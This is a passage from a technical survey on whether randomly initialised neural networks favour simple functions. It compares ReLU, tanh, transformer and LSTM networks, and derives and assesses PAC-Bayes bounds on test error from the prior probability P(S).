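Depth also matters in ReLU networks, though less than in erf networks. Yang and Salman found that, for 128-bit inputs, the depth at which degree k has its largest share increases with k. For example, a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and no thresholds gives no weight to products of three bits. A ReLU's output is half its input plus half the input's absolute value, so the part of the network's output that changes sign with the input is linear. A second hidden layer introduces products of three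 bits, but their share falls again beyond a certain depth.

One form of bias holds for every fully connected network, whatever its activation function. Yang and Salman proved that

μ_0 ≥ μ_2 ≥ μ_4 ≥ … and μ_1 ≥ μ_3 ≥ μ_5 ≥ …

The prior can therefore be flat, but it can't give a product of five bits more variance than a product of three bits. This has been called a very weak kind of simplicity bias, since it allows white noise.

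Mingard and colleagues replied in their 2019 perceptron paper that the white-noise setting lies deep in the chaotic regime. They tested tanh networks on seven-bit inputs to confirm this. In the chaotic regime, without thresholds, the simplicity bias weakened as they added layers. In the ordered regime, with very large thresholds (σ_b = 10), the simplicity bias remained and the constant functions became more probable. With enough depth, the prior therefore becomes useless for learning in either regime, because it favours no functions in the chaotic regime and only constant functions in the ordered regime.

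This reply explains why the exception occurs, but the exception still stands. Weights of ordinary size can also make a network chaotic. An erf network without thresholds becomes chaotic when σ_w² exceeds π/4 (about 0.79), so the common choice of σ_w² = 1 is enough. But at σ_w² = 1 a small correlation shrinks by less than 1% per layer, compared with about 15% at σ_w² = 4, so removing nearly all the simplicity bias takes both large weights and many layers.

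### Activations, normalisation, skip connections and gates

Di Lillo and colleagues used the same stretch factor χ to classify activation functions, for networks without thresholds whose weights keep the average signal size the same in every layer. ReLU and leaky ReLU, which lets a small part of negative signals through, lie exactly on the boundary between ordered and chaotic. Tanh is chaotic, and so are the square and higher powers of ReLU. In numerical tests on ReLU networks, at least 99% of the variance fell on only a few frequencies at every depth tested. Their table lists GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, as ordered, but its stretch factor works out at about 1.07, just inside the chaotic range.

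Teney and colleagues tested a wider range of components. They drew weights uniformly from a standard initialisation range, multiplied them by an adjustable factor, and applied the grid-based complexity measures described earlier. Width had no effect on complexity. Almost every random ReLU network had low complexity, whatever its depth or weight size. Complexity rose slightly with depth and weight size for GELU and similar smooth activations, and dramatically for tanh, Gaussian and sine activations.

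Three other components changed these results:

- Layer normalisation shifts and rescales a layer's signals to mean zero and variance one. Placed before each activation, it removed the effect of weight size for every activation function, because larger weights no longer produced larger signals.
- Residual connections, also called skip connections, add a layer's input to its output. They brought complexity down to some of the lowest levels measured, for all activations and at any depth. Teney and colleagues' explanation is that the signal can bypass the stack of nonlinear steps.
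- Gating multiplies one internal signal by another. It raised complexity, even in ReLU networks, and the effect grew with depth and weight size. Multiplication lowers correlations: if two independent signals with mean zero each have a correlation of 0.9 between two inputs, their product has a correlation of only 0.81.

One network with no preference among frequencies has a single layer of sine units, each with a fixed frequency, and only the phases and output weights vary. With random weights, its output looks like white noise. Gradient descent can fit it to training data, but its predictions elsewhere are essentially random. This is direct evidence that flexibility and trainability alone do not produce a useful bias.

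ReLU networks approach constant functions as they get deeper, yet their measured complexity hardly changed. One likely reason is that the compression measure divides each network's range of outputs into ten levels, however narrow that range is. A nearly constant function can therefore score as high as one that has the same shape but varies much more.

Other measures can reverse the ranking of activations. *Critical Points of Random Neural Networks* (2025) counts the points where the output is locally flat, such as peaks and valleys. As the grid became finer, the count rose for ReLU networks but stayed roughly constant for tanh networks. ReLU outputs thus vary slowly overall but have fine wrinkles that a coarse grid misses. *Phase Transitions in the Fluctuations of Functionals of Random Neural Networks* (2026) finds that networks on the boundary also resemble chaotic ones in how quantities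 computed from their outputs fluctuate at great depth, though the rates differ.

Because weight size matters so much for some activations, the prior at initialisation may no longer describe an architecture once training has changed its weights. Teney and colleagues tested this by training networks to reproduce a photograph and then shuffling the weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement. ReLU networks returned to low complexity, whereas tanh, Gaussian and sine networks kept some of the complexity they had gained. The change in weight sizes during training therefore preserves the bias towards simple functions in ReLU networks but partly changes the prior in the others.

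### A general property or a product of popular parts?

Teney and colleagues conclude that each architecture is biased towards a particular level of complexity, which need not be low. They argue that networks usually favour simple functions because of popular components such as ReLUs, layer normalisation and residual connections. They suggest that these components became popular because they suit real data, which often contain simple patterns. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) also gives an example of a task that these components suit less well, which is reproducing sharp edges in images. A bias towards smooth functions makes this harder.

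Their conclusion needs two qualifications. For tanh or sine units, the preferred complexity changes with the weight scale, so it depends on the weight distribution as well as the architecture. And a network that typically computes complex functions need not prefer them, because complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. In the 32-layer erf network, for example, degree 3 gets five times the variance of degree 1 only because there are five times as many products of three bits as single bits. On Boolean inputs, Yang and Salman's theorem rules out a preference for complex functions, at least among products whose degrees are both odd or both even.

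Wide, fully connected networks seem, in general, not to favour high-degree products over low-degree ones of the same parity. A strong preference for simple functions, however, depends on the components and the weight scale. This fits both the experiments and the reply of Mingard and colleagues, since the chaotic regime exists for tanh but not for ReLU and so also depends on the choice of component.

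The explanation for why these components are popular is less certain. The results of Schoenholz and colleagues suggest an alternative. Very deep networks train well only near the boundary between order and chaos, so researchers looking for components that make training easier would also have avoided strongly chaotic networks. Low complexity might then be partly a by-product of trainability. The experiments on random networks cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

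It is also unclear to what extent architectures that favour simple functions favour the same ones. Ebtekar and colleagues call for research into whether successful architectures share a nearly universal bias before training. Similar complexity scores would not be enough to show this.

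## Do randomly initialised transformers and recurrent networks favour simple functions?

Networks that process sequences, such as transformers and LSTMs, reuse the same weights at every position, so the results for fully connected networks do not directly apply to them. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network that was widely used for language before transformers.

An LSTM reads a bit string from left to right, using each bit to update a list of numbers called its state. Multipliers between 0 and 1, called gates, control how much of the old state it keeps at each update. The label depends on the state after the last bit.

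A transformer processes all positions together. It turns each bit into a vector and adds another vector that encodes the bit's position. Each layer has two steps. The first, attention, gives each position a weighted average of information from all positions, with weights that depend on how well pairs of vectors match. The second passes each position's vector through a small fully connected network, often called an MLP. The label depends on the final vector at one position, usually that of an extra symbol added to the string.

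### Sensitivity at random weights

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, compared random transformers and recurrent networks, mostly on 20-bit strings. They divided average sensitivity by string length, which is the probability that flipping a random bit of a random string changes the label. This is 0 for a constant function, 1 for parity and about 1/2 for a uniformly random function.

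The gap in sensitivity between transformers and LSTMs depended on the size of the weights. When the researchers used weights far bigger than those in normal use, drawn uniformly between −10 and 10 or from a bell curve with standard deviation 10, most transformers had a sensitivity close to zero. The LSTMs were much more sensitive, though less so than uniformly random functions. Even transformers with 12 layers were less sensitive than recurrent networks with one. With Xavier initialisation, a common method that uses smaller weights in wider layers, both kinds of network had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was only somewhat lower.

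Bhattamishra and colleagues also looked for parity on five-bit strings. There are 2^32 functions of five bits, so under a uniform prior parity would turn up about once in 4.3 billion draws. Among 10 million small LSTMs with weights between −10 and 10, about one in 30,000 computed it, while none of 10 million transformers did. This suggests that parity is at least a hundred times rarer in random transformers than in random LSTMs. It doesn't show that parity is rarer in transformers than under a uniform prior, because ten million uniformly random functions would almost certainly not include it either.

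The LSTM result differs from the pattern in fully connected ReLU networks, which almost never compute parity on long inputs. A network that applies the same step to each bit in turn can compute parity with only a two-state memory that switches at each 1. Parity is therefore a simple function for such a network, despite having the highest possible sensitivity.

Bhattamishra and colleagues are unsure why random transformers are less sensitive, but they noticed that attention in these networks was concentrated almost entirely on a few positions. Earlier theory shows that transformers with such "hard" attention can compute only functions that shallow circuits of AND and OR gates can express, and these functions have low average sensitivity. This could explain the low sensitivity of transformers initialised with large weights, which produce large differences between matching scores. With the small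 weights used in practice, attention is close to a plain average over all positions, so the low sensitivity there needs a different explanation.

### A theorem about long strings

Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin supplied much of that explanation in *Why are sensitive functions hard for transformers?* (2024). If the weights are bounded, each position in a string of length N receives at most a fixed multiple of 1/N of the attention. Flipping one bit therefore changes the vector that determines the label by only about 1/N. Layer normalisation can undo this effect because it divides each vector by the standard deviation of its components, which magnifies small differences when that deviation is close to zero. Their bound on a bit's influence is 1/N times the combined magnification across all the layers.

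*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* turns this bound into a theorem about the volume of weight space. Take a transformer with L layers and vectors of D components, and draw its weights at random. With probability 1, for every sufficiently large N there are at least

N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

strings of length N on which no single flip changes the label. The proof works because a vector has a tiny standard deviation only if D − 1 independent quantities are all close to zero, which is very unlikely when D is large.

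Some functions have no such strings. For almost every setting of the weights, there is a length beyond which the transformer fails to compute a given function of this kind. The settings that compute it at every length therefore have zero volume, although at any one length the volume can be positive. For 100-bit strings, the relevant quantities are:

| Function | Average number of flips that change the label | Strings that no single flip affects | Excluded for long strings? |
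|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of all bits | 100 | None | Yes |
| Parity of four chosen bits | 4 | None | Yes |
| First bit | 1 | None | Yes |
| Majority (more ones than zeros) | 8 | 84% | No |

The theorem requires some strings to be completely insensitive, so it excludes "return the first bit", one of the simplest functions by almost any measure, but not majority, which is eight times as sensitive on average. A uniformly random function has about one completely insensitive string on average, and none with probability 37%, so the guarantee for transformers does reflect a bias.

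Several assumptions limit how far the theorem applies to real networks. The vectors for symbols and positions are fixed, and the other weights come from a uniform distribution over a bounded region or from a normal distribution much narrower than usual. The theorem also requires the string length N to be "sufficiently large", which can mean very long strings. For a transformer with 12 layers and 768 components, the size of the smallest GPT-2 language model, the guaranteed number of strings is about N^27. At N = 100 that would be 10^54, but only about 10^30 strings of that length exist, so the guarantee can't hold until N is above 200.

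The theorem also requires the output to stay at least a fixed distance from zero at every input length. The prior over functions has no such requirement, because the label depends only on the output's sign. On inputs of length N, a transformer that outputs +1/N when the first bit is 1 and −1/N otherwise would always give the right label but would not meet the theorem's requirement.

This requirement is even more restrictive for standard implementations, which add a small constant to the variance in layer normalisation to avoid dividing by zero. The added constant limits the magnification, so for long enough strings no setting of the weights can compute anything but a constant function. With a typical value of 10^-5 and two layers, however, the limit is so high that the proof applies only to strings of billions of bits or more.

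Experiments in the same study used 100-bit strings and 500 random transformers for each of four ways of drawing the weights. In all four cases, the great majority of strings had a sensitivity of zero or close to it. The researchers then trained 50 transformers on each of several tasks with 10,000 examples. All those trained on "return the first bit" and majority learned the task perfectly, but those trained on parity failed. The theorem excludes both parity and the first bit, so at this length it doesn't predict which functions transformers can learn.

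### Untrained language models

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so we can also test which sequences it favours before training. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) defined small languages of expressions that generate sequences of numbers, so that they could directly measure how short a description each sequence has. The trained model GPT-3 gave exponentially higher probability to sequences with shorter descriptions. Randomly initialised GPT models also gave higher probability to completions that made the whole sequence simple.

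A model can have such a preference without detecting a pattern. If it gave the same token the highest probability whatever the input, it would produce that token over and over, which is about as simple as a sequence can be. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) report a partial version of this behaviour. They fed thousands of random sequences to untrained models and recorded the most probable next token for each. In GPT-2-style models with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single token was the most probable for between 2.6% and 10.2% of inputs, compared with 0.002% if all tokens were equally likely. The favoured token varied with the random weights.

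The cause is the effect that makes deep ReLU networks nearly constant. ReLU and GELU units give mostly positive outputs, which pushes the vectors for unrelated inputs in a common direction. For inputs at right angles, one ReLU layer raises the correlation from 0 to 1/π, or 0.32, as in the earlier calculation for fully connected networks. Attention then strengthens the effect. Suppose each position's vector consists of a shared part, with 1/π of the variance, and an independent part with the rest. Averaging over T positions leaves the shared part unchanged and divides the variance of the independent part by T, so the correlation between the averages for two different sequences is

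(1/π) / [1/π + (1 − 1/π)/T] = T / (T + π − 1)

For 128 positions this is 0.98. Residual connections weaken the effect in complete models because they carry each position's own vector forward. In a 12-layer model, Li and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.46 between the final vectors for different random inputs. The similarity fell to 0.25 without attention and to almost exactly zero without the MLPs.

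The token preference differs greatly between architectures in Li and colleagues' figures, although they describe it as consistent. In a model built like Meta's LLaMA-2, the favourite token ranked first for less than 0.1% of inputs, only slightly more than the most frequent token would reach by chance. One likely reason is that LLaMA-2 uses gated units, which multiply random signals together. The products are negative as often as positive, so they do not push all vectors in the same direction.

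### Is the output just nearly constant?

Even in the most extreme case, the model predicts its most common token on just over 10% of inputs, so these models are far from constant. The shared direction has a larger effect when there are only two labels. If the label is the sign of a random weighted sum of the final vector's entries, two inputs with a similarity of 0.46 get the same label about 65% of the time.

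For bit strings of a fixed length, the outputs are probably closer to constant than that. The vectors that encode positions are identical for every string, so they contribute the same amount when attention averages over all positions. The part that depends on the bits varies by only about 1/√N between random strings. Almost every string therefore gets the same label, unless the fixed part leaves the output close to zero. This would also explain why the sensitivity of random transformers fell as Bhattamishra and colleagues used longer strings, while that of LSTMs stayed quite high even at 200 bits.

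Average sensitivity can't distinguish a smooth function from a nearly constant one. If a function gives the label 1 to a randomly scattered share p of strings, flipping one bit changes the label with probability 2p(1 − p). For p = 5% this is 0.095, slightly less than the 0.1 for the parity of four bits out of 40, even though the labels are random and the parity function is balanced and highly regular. A better test would compare each random network's sensitivity with 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of strings that the network labels 1. If the sensitivity were well below that, the network would be giving similar strings the same label more often than the imbalance alone explains.

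Parity outputs 0 and 1 equally often, so the LSTMs that computed it indicate that the LSTM prior must favour at least one regular function for reasons other than a lopsided output. For transformers with ordinary initial weights, much of the measured simplicity may well be due to outputs that are nearly constant.

### What survives training

After training, the preference for particular tokens leaves only a faint trace, far too weak to determine what the model predicts. Li and colleagues compared models before and after training on web text and found a small correlation between their final-layer outputs on random inputs, which was consistently higher than for models with different starting weights. A statistical test based on this trace linked all four trained models they checked to their own initial weights and found no significant link in four mismatched pairs.

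The general difference in sensitivity between transformers and LSTMs persists through training. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained both on sets of 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels, starting from Xavier initialisation. Sensitivity rose in both during training, but once they fitted every label, the transformers computed much less sensitive functions than the LSTMs. Because the labels were random, there is no correct answer on new strings, so the difference reflects only the networks and the training method.

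They then used targets that depend on only a few bits, and in some cases gave a share of the training examples the wrong label:

| Target | Transformers | LSTMs |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of all 40 bits | Failed | Learned it |
| Parity of 4 bits out of 40 | Learned it | Fitted the training set but scored about 50% on new strings |
| The same, with 5–20% wrong labels | Learned it | Same failure |
| Ten random functions of 5 bits out of 50, with 10% wrong labels | Learned all ten | Below 75% on new strings |

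In a further experiment, the first bit of each string determined whether its label was the parity of all 30 bits or of only four. LSTMs learned the 30-bit parity but scored 50% on strings labelled by the four-bit parity. Transformers trained on the same examples did the reverse.

Bhattamishra and colleagues say that low sensitivity does not directly explain why transformers learn sparse parities, so these results do not establish that the initial bias is responsible. The two networks also did not always differ. Both learned both kinds of parity at lengths up to 20, and they performed similarly when the strings varied in length. On two collections of film reviews, transformers did not end up less sensitive than LSTMs.

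Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared transformers with fully connected networks on the parity of half the input bits. With 16-bit inputs, both learned the rule from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of all possible strings. Paren counts this as a case where simplicity bias helps, but the simplicity involved can't be low sensitivity. A parity of 8 bits has a sensitivity of 8, exactly the average for a uniformly random function of 16 bits, so a preference for low sensitivity would not favour it over memorisation.

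When some labels were wrong, the transformers coped better, while the fully connected networks tended to memorise the errors. The fully connected networks did better on parities of more bits. With 80,000 examples and 10,000 training steps, the fully connected network learned parities on 22-bit inputs, while the transformer could not fit the training set for 18 bits. Given ten times as many steps, the transformer learned the 18-bit rule perfectly, so its difficulty was at least partly slow training, which the prior over functions does not measure. The comparison is also uneven, as Paren acknowledges. At the same width setting, the transformer had about 35 times as many weights, and only the transformer was trained with dropout and weight decay, which both discourage memorisation.

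A preference for simple functions can also do harm when the inputs contain errors. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) calculated each label from a clean string, then flipped some bits before showing the string to the network. The network had to learn the rule for clean strings. Transformers did this for sparse parities and for majorities of an odd number of bits, and the median transformer beat the best of 300 LSTMs on the majorities. Transformers failed on most of 3,200 random functions of five to eight bits, even though they predicted the labels of noisy strings nearly as well as possible.

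Often the failure can occur without any bias, because noise changes which function predicts best. Suppose the label is 1 when at least two of four bits are 1, and each bit is flipped with probability 0.32. If the noisy string has exactly one 1, the clean string had two or more with probability 54%, so the best guess is 1. The best predictor for noisy strings is therefore "at least one bit is 1". The training objective rewards a network for learning this function, although its sensitivity is 0.5 rather than the original function's 1.5 and it is wrong on a quarter of clean strings.

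To isolate the effect of the bias, Peters and colleagues built a target that predicted noisy examples almost as well as the best predictor but was much more sensitive. Transformers learned the simpler function, while LSTMs memorised the training set. With a reward for sensitivity in the training objective, transformers could learn the true target, but only if the reward was roughly the right size. The same reward usually failed to make them learn the four-bit majority, where the simpler function predicts noisy examples clearly better than the true rule.

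## Can the prior be turned into a bound on test error?

The prior can be turned into a bound on test error for a network picked at random from those that fit the training set. The bound depends on the architecture and the labels only through P(S), the probability that a network with random weights labels every training example correctly. One can compare the bound with the measured test error. The proof uses PAC-Bayes theory, which David McAllester founded in the late 1990s. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", because the guarantee holds for most training sets and limits the error without ruling it out.

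### The theorem

Choose a prior P over functions before seeing any data. A function here must label every possible input, not just a fixed list. Then draw m training examples independently from the same source as the future test examples. Let Q be another distribution over functions, which may depend on the training examples. Write ê for the average training error of a function drawn from Q, and ε for its average error on new examples. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far Q lies from P:

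KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(f) ln [Q(f) / P(f)]

It is zero when the two distributions are equal, and it grows as Q concentrates on functions that are improbable under P. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a version of the theorem that John Langford and Matthias Seeger derived in 2001. With a probability of at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set, every Q satisfies

ê ln(ê/ε) + (1 − ê) ln[(1 − ê)/(1 − ε)] ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

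The left side grows with the gap between the training error and the true error, so the gap can be large only if Q is far from the prior or there are few examples.

Now let Q be the posterior.

1. Every function that fits has Q(f) = P(f)/P(S), so the ratio Q(f)/P(f) is 1/P(S) for all of them. The posterior probabilities add up to one, so KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/P(S)).
2. Functions drawn from the posterior make no training errors, so ê = 0. The left side becomes −ln(1 − ε).

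Together these give

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

The bound includes neither the number of weights nor any measure of complexity, so a good bound shows that the prior suits the data. The prior may suit the data because it favours simple functions and the data are simple, but any other bias they shared would have the same effect.

P(S) is also the product of the probability of getting the first label right, the probability of getting the second right given the first, and so on through the training set. Apart from a small correction, the theorem guarantees an accuracy of at least the geometric mean of these m probabilities. Under a uniform prior, each probability is 1/2, and with 10,000 examples the bound on the error is 50.07%, which is no better than guessing.

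### Estimating P(S)

Valle Pérez and colleagues calculated P(S) from the Gaussian process limit, which requires the kernel value for every pair of training images. There is a formula for these values in fully connected ReLU networks. For more complicated architectures, Valle-Pérez and Louis estimated the kernel by simulation in *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020). They drew one random network for every ten training images, ran all the images through each network, and averaged the products of the activations in the last hidden layer.

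P(S) is then the probability that a Gaussian vector has the correct sign for every training image, which has no formula for thousands of images. The 2018 study also replaced the sharp step from output to label with a smooth S-shaped curve, so a positive output makes the label 1 likely but not certain.

The researchers estimated the remaining integral by expectation propagation. This method treats each training label as a constraint on the Gaussian vector and replaces that constraint with a Gaussian factor. It adjusts one factor at a time to match the mean and variance that the true constraint would produce, and repeats this until the factors stop changing. The resulting product of Gaussians is easy to integrate, and its integral is the estimate of P(S).

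Nothing guarantees that the estimate is accurate. In the tests described earlier, the method seemed to overestimate probabilities, which would make a bound look tighter than it should, and its log probabilities differed from a cruder method's by up to about 10%. The method also has to invert an m × m kernel matrix, which takes time that grows as m³, so Valle-Pérez and Louis put the practical limit at around 100,000 training images.

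### The bounds of 2018

Valle Pérez and colleagues took 10,000 training images from each of MNIST, CIFAR10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). They labelled the first five classes 0 and the other five 1. They then used SGD to train a convolutional network with four hidden layers and a fully connected network with one, until the networks made no training errors. The last column of the table gives the P(S) implied by each bound, with δ = 0.05.

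| Network | Images | Test error | Bound | Implied P(S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | MNIST | 2.3% | 13.4% | 10^−619 |
| Convolutional | Fashion-MNIST | 7.1% | 17.5% | 10^−830 |
| Convolutional | CIFAR10 | 32.0% | 48.5% | 10^−2876 |
| Fully connected | MNIST | 3.1% | 16.9% | 10^−798 |
| Fully connected | Fashion-MNIST | 7.0% | 18.8% | 10^−899 |
| Fully connected | CIFAR10 | 34.1% | 51.8% | 10^−3164 |

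For the convolutional network on MNIST, −ln(1 − 0.134) is 0.1439. Multiplying by m − 1 = 9,999 gives 1,439, and subtracting ln(2m/δ) = 12.9 leaves ln(1/P(S)) ≈ 1,426. So about one random network in 10^619 would label all 10,000 images correctly. A uniform prior would give these labels a far smaller probability of 2^(−10,000), or about 10^−3010. Dividing 1,426 by 10,000 gives 0.143 per image, which corresponds to predicting each successive label with a probability of 87%.

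The CIFAR10 results are much weaker. The convolutional network's bound is barely below 50%. The fully connected network's bound is above 50%, so its estimated prior gave the true labels a lower probability than coin tosses would. That network still classified 66% of test images correctly after training, and at this sample size the bound explains almost none of that success.

A 10% numerical error in ln(1/P(S)) would matter little for MNIST, moving the convolutional network's bound only to 12.2% or 14.6%. On CIFAR10, the same error would move the bound to 45.0% or 51.8%, either side of the 50% error expected from random guessing.

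Valle Pérez and colleagues also replaced a growing share of the training labels with random ones. The test error and the bound rose together on all three collections, and the estimated P(S) fell by many orders of magnitude. Classical bounds cannot reproduce the rise in error. They often rely on the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a network can label in every possible way, and this number is the same for true and random labels.

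For random labels, the bound is almost certain to be weak, whatever the prior. The prior probability P(S), averaged over all 2^m ways to label m inputs, is exactly 2^(−m). A random labelling therefore has at most a 1 in k chance of being at least k times as probable as the average. For 10,000 random labels, the chance of an error bound below 40% is less than 10^−797.

### Testing the bound more widely

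Valle-Pérez and Louis proposed seven criteria for a good bound and tested their own bound in more than 1,000 experiments, with 19 architectures and five image datasets. The table summarises their own assessment.

| What a bound should do | How this one performed |
|---|---|
| Rise with the complexity of the data | Usually ranked the collections correctly once the training set was large enough |
| Fall with more training data as the error does | Followed the overall slope of the learning curves |
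| Reflect differences between architectures | Correlated with the error, but the infinite-width theory cannot reflect layer width |
| Reflect differences between training methods | Failed, because the calculation ignores the training method |
| Be close to the true error | Fairly close, and never above 100% |
| Be cheap to compute | Among the more expensive bounds |
| Be rigorous | Proved for sampling from the posterior, but not for SGD or the approximations to P(S) |

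In one architecture test, Valle-Pérez and Louis varied the type of pooling in a convolutional network. On 1,000 images of handwritten Japanese characters, the bound correctly ranked average pooling ahead of max pooling, and both ahead of no pooling. It also correlated with test error across modern designs trained on 15,000 images. However, the differences in error between these designs were small, and Valle-Pérez and Louis could not tell whether the remaining mismatches came from SGD or from the numerical approximations.

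They also proved a version that covers a single function drawn from the posterior, where the earlier theorem covers only the average error over many draws. A simplified form of the argument goes as follows:

1. Fix an error rate ε and call a function bad if its error is higher. A bad function fits m independent examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^m.
2. Averaged over training sets, the bad functions that fit therefore have a total prior probability of at most (1 − ε)^m. By Markov's inequality, the total exceeds (1 − ε)^m/δ for at most a share δ of training sets.
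3. Dividing by P(S) turns prior probabilities into posterior ones. For all other training sets, a function drawn from the posterior is bad with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^m/(δ P(S)).

Call this last probability γ and solve for ε. The full theorem also lets the error rate depend on the training set, which adds ln m and replaces m with m − 1. With a probability of at least 1 − δ over training sets and at least 1 − γ over draws from the posterior,

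−ln(1 − ε) < [ln(1/P(S)) + ln m + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ)] / (m − 1)

The stronger guarantee costs almost nothing. With γ = 0.05, the bound for the convolutional network on MNIST rises from 13.40% to 13.42%.

The narrow-teacher theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues uses the same kind of count, with the probability of matching the teacher in place of P(S). Any network that matches the teacher also fits the training set, so P(S) is at least as large. The bound based on P(S) does not assume a small teacher, but it requires a new estimate of P(S) for each training set.

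### Predicting learning curves

A learning curve shows how test error falls as the training set grows. For neural networks, the error often follows a power law, b·m^(−α), where m is the size of the training set. The exponent α depends mainly on the data and is smaller for harder data. Valle-Pérez and Louis showed that the bound should then follow the same power law.

Let e_i be the probability that the posterior after i examples mislabels the next one. By the product formula, ln(1/P(S)) is the sum of −ln(1 − e_i), which is close to the sum of the e_i when the errors are small. If the average error is b·m^(−α), with α between 0 and 1, the sum is about b·m^(1−α)/(1 − α). Dividing by m gives

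bound ≈ [1/(1 − α)] × b·m^(−α)

On a logarithmic plot, the bound therefore runs parallel to the true error and exceeds it by a constant factor of 1/(1 − α). The factor is 2 for α = 0.5 and 5 for α = 0.8, so the bound is proportionally looser on easy data, where the error falls fast. The bound exceeds the true error because ln(1/P(S)) includes every mistake made while the training set was still small.

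The exact factor holds only if the posterior's error probability varies little between images and training sets. The factor can be larger if the posterior puts almost all its probability on one label for nearly every image, and some of those labels are wrong. The proof also assumes that the posterior probability of a wrong label never gets close to 1, because each such mistake adds a lot to ln(1/P(S)). An image whose correct label has a posterior probability of one in a million adds 13.8, as much as 97 average images in the MNIST example.

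In the experiments, the bound's slope matched the overall slope of the learning curves, and the exponents clustered by dataset. Valle-Pérez and Louis also estimated the exponent α from the ratio of bound to error, and the result correlated with the measured exponent. In the 2018 results for the convolutional network, this ratio is 5.8 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR10, which would correspond to exponents of about 0.83 and 0.34. Exponents taken directly from the bound were somewhat inaccurate, probably because expectation propagation introduces an error that changes with training set size. Some CIFAR10 curves also departed from a power law.

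### SGD and the choice of prior

The proof covers functions drawn from the posterior, not those that SGD finds. The general theorem does apply to SGD, though, at a price. If Q is the distribution of functions that SGD finds, and all of them fit the training set, then

KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/P(S)) + KL(Q‖posterior)

SGD has its own valid bound, which includes an extra term for its divergence from the posterior. In the MNIST example, an extra divergence of 100 would raise the bound from 13.4% to 14.3%, and one of 1,000 would raise it to 21.6%. SGD can therefore favour some functions much more than the posterior does while the bound remains useful. But the size of the extra term is unknown for realistic networks, because it depends on the probabilities of functions too rare to sample repeatedly. *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025) concludes that training methods such as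 SGD approximate the posterior in wide networks, but that the approximation can break down when networks learn features.

Valle-Pérez and Louis also argue that the bound's success for trained networks supports the idea that SGD samples functions much as the posterior would. This support is limited because, when the bound is 13.4% and the error is 2.3%, many training methods that differ from posterior sampling would also satisfy the bound. The agreement in trends across datasets is better evidence, but any training method that does worse on harder data would produce some of that agreement.

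Another objection is that the bound depends on the variance assumed for the random weights, which affects the kernel and so P(S). Valle Pérez and colleagues used a standard deviation parameter of 10 for the fully connected network and 1 for the convolutional one. When they used 1 for the fully connected network as well, the bound was higher for MNIST than for Fashion-MNIST, which is the wrong order. They also found that the variance of the weights after training was about a tenth of what they had assumed. With the measured variances, the bounds were above 50% at every level of label corruption. They suggested that SGD may have a stronger bias towards good solutions than random sampling does.

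At least part of this sensitivity may come from the method of calculation. In a ReLU network without thresholds, rescaling all the weights never changes a label, so the true P(S) cannot depend on the overall weight scale. The calculated value does depend on it if the step from output to label is smooth, because very small outputs make every label nearly a coin toss. The prior also has to be fixed before seeing the data, so the variance of trained weights is not an obvious choice for it.

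Valle-Pérez and Louis largely avoided the problem in their 2020 experiments. They used a sharp step with no random thresholds, and based the prior on the same distribution from which they drew the starting weights for training, so they had no separate variance to choose.

*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) explains that trying a few priors and keeping the best also loosens the bound only slightly. Guaranteeing k bounds at once adds ln k to the numerator, or only 4.6 for 100 priors. But the guarantee no longer holds if one adjusts a continuous range of settings to maximise P(S). In the extreme case, a prior concentrated on a single function that memorises the training set would have P(S) = 1, but that function could still misclassify every new image.

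### Can the bound rank models?

A low upper bound guarantees a low test error, but the error can also be low when the bound is high. Lotfi and colleagues make the related argument that marginal likelihood measures how probable the data were before any learning, whereas test error depends on the predictions after learning. A model with a vague prior can predict the first examples badly, then learn quickly and end up more accurate than other models, but its early mistakes still lower its marginal likelihood.

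Their clearest example uses 100 noisy points from a curve made of waves of nine frequencies. One model could use only the three lowest frequencies, and the other could use all nine. After about 50 points, the larger model predicted new points better, but its log marginal likelihood for all 100 points was 28.9, compared with 53.8 for the smaller model. The smaller model had the higher marginal likelihood until there were 297 points.

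They also compared 25 convolutional and residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. When the prior kept the weights close to zero, networks with a higher estimated marginal likelihood tended to be more accurate. As the prior became wider, the correlation turned negative, although test accuracy hardly changed. Choosing the network with the highest marginal likelihood would have been worse than choosing at random with these wider priors.

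This experiment doesn't directly contradict the results of Valle-Pérez and Louis, because it used a different estimate. Lotfi and colleagues used the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian to the weights around one trained solution. This leaves out every other region of weight space that fits the data, and it heavily penalises networks with many weights. Valle-Pérez and Louis found a positive correlation across architectures using a Gaussian process estimate, which covers all the functions that fit the data and does not depend on the number of weights.

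However, early mistakes raise the bound whichever estimate is used. Suppose a second network in the MNIST example ended up equally accurate but learned more slowly at first, which added 693 to its ln(1/P(S)), as much as guessing 1,000 labels by coin toss would add. Its bound would be 19.2% instead of 13.4%.

As a partial remedy, Lotfi and colleagues propose a conditional marginal likelihood, which counts only the predictions for the later part of the training set. It correlated with test accuracy much more consistently than the full marginal likelihood did. It also corresponds to a valid PAC-Bayes bound, in which the early examples shape the prior and only the later ones count as data. Such bounds are often tighter, but they explain less about random initialisation, because the prior already reflects much of the learning.

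### How it compares with other bounds

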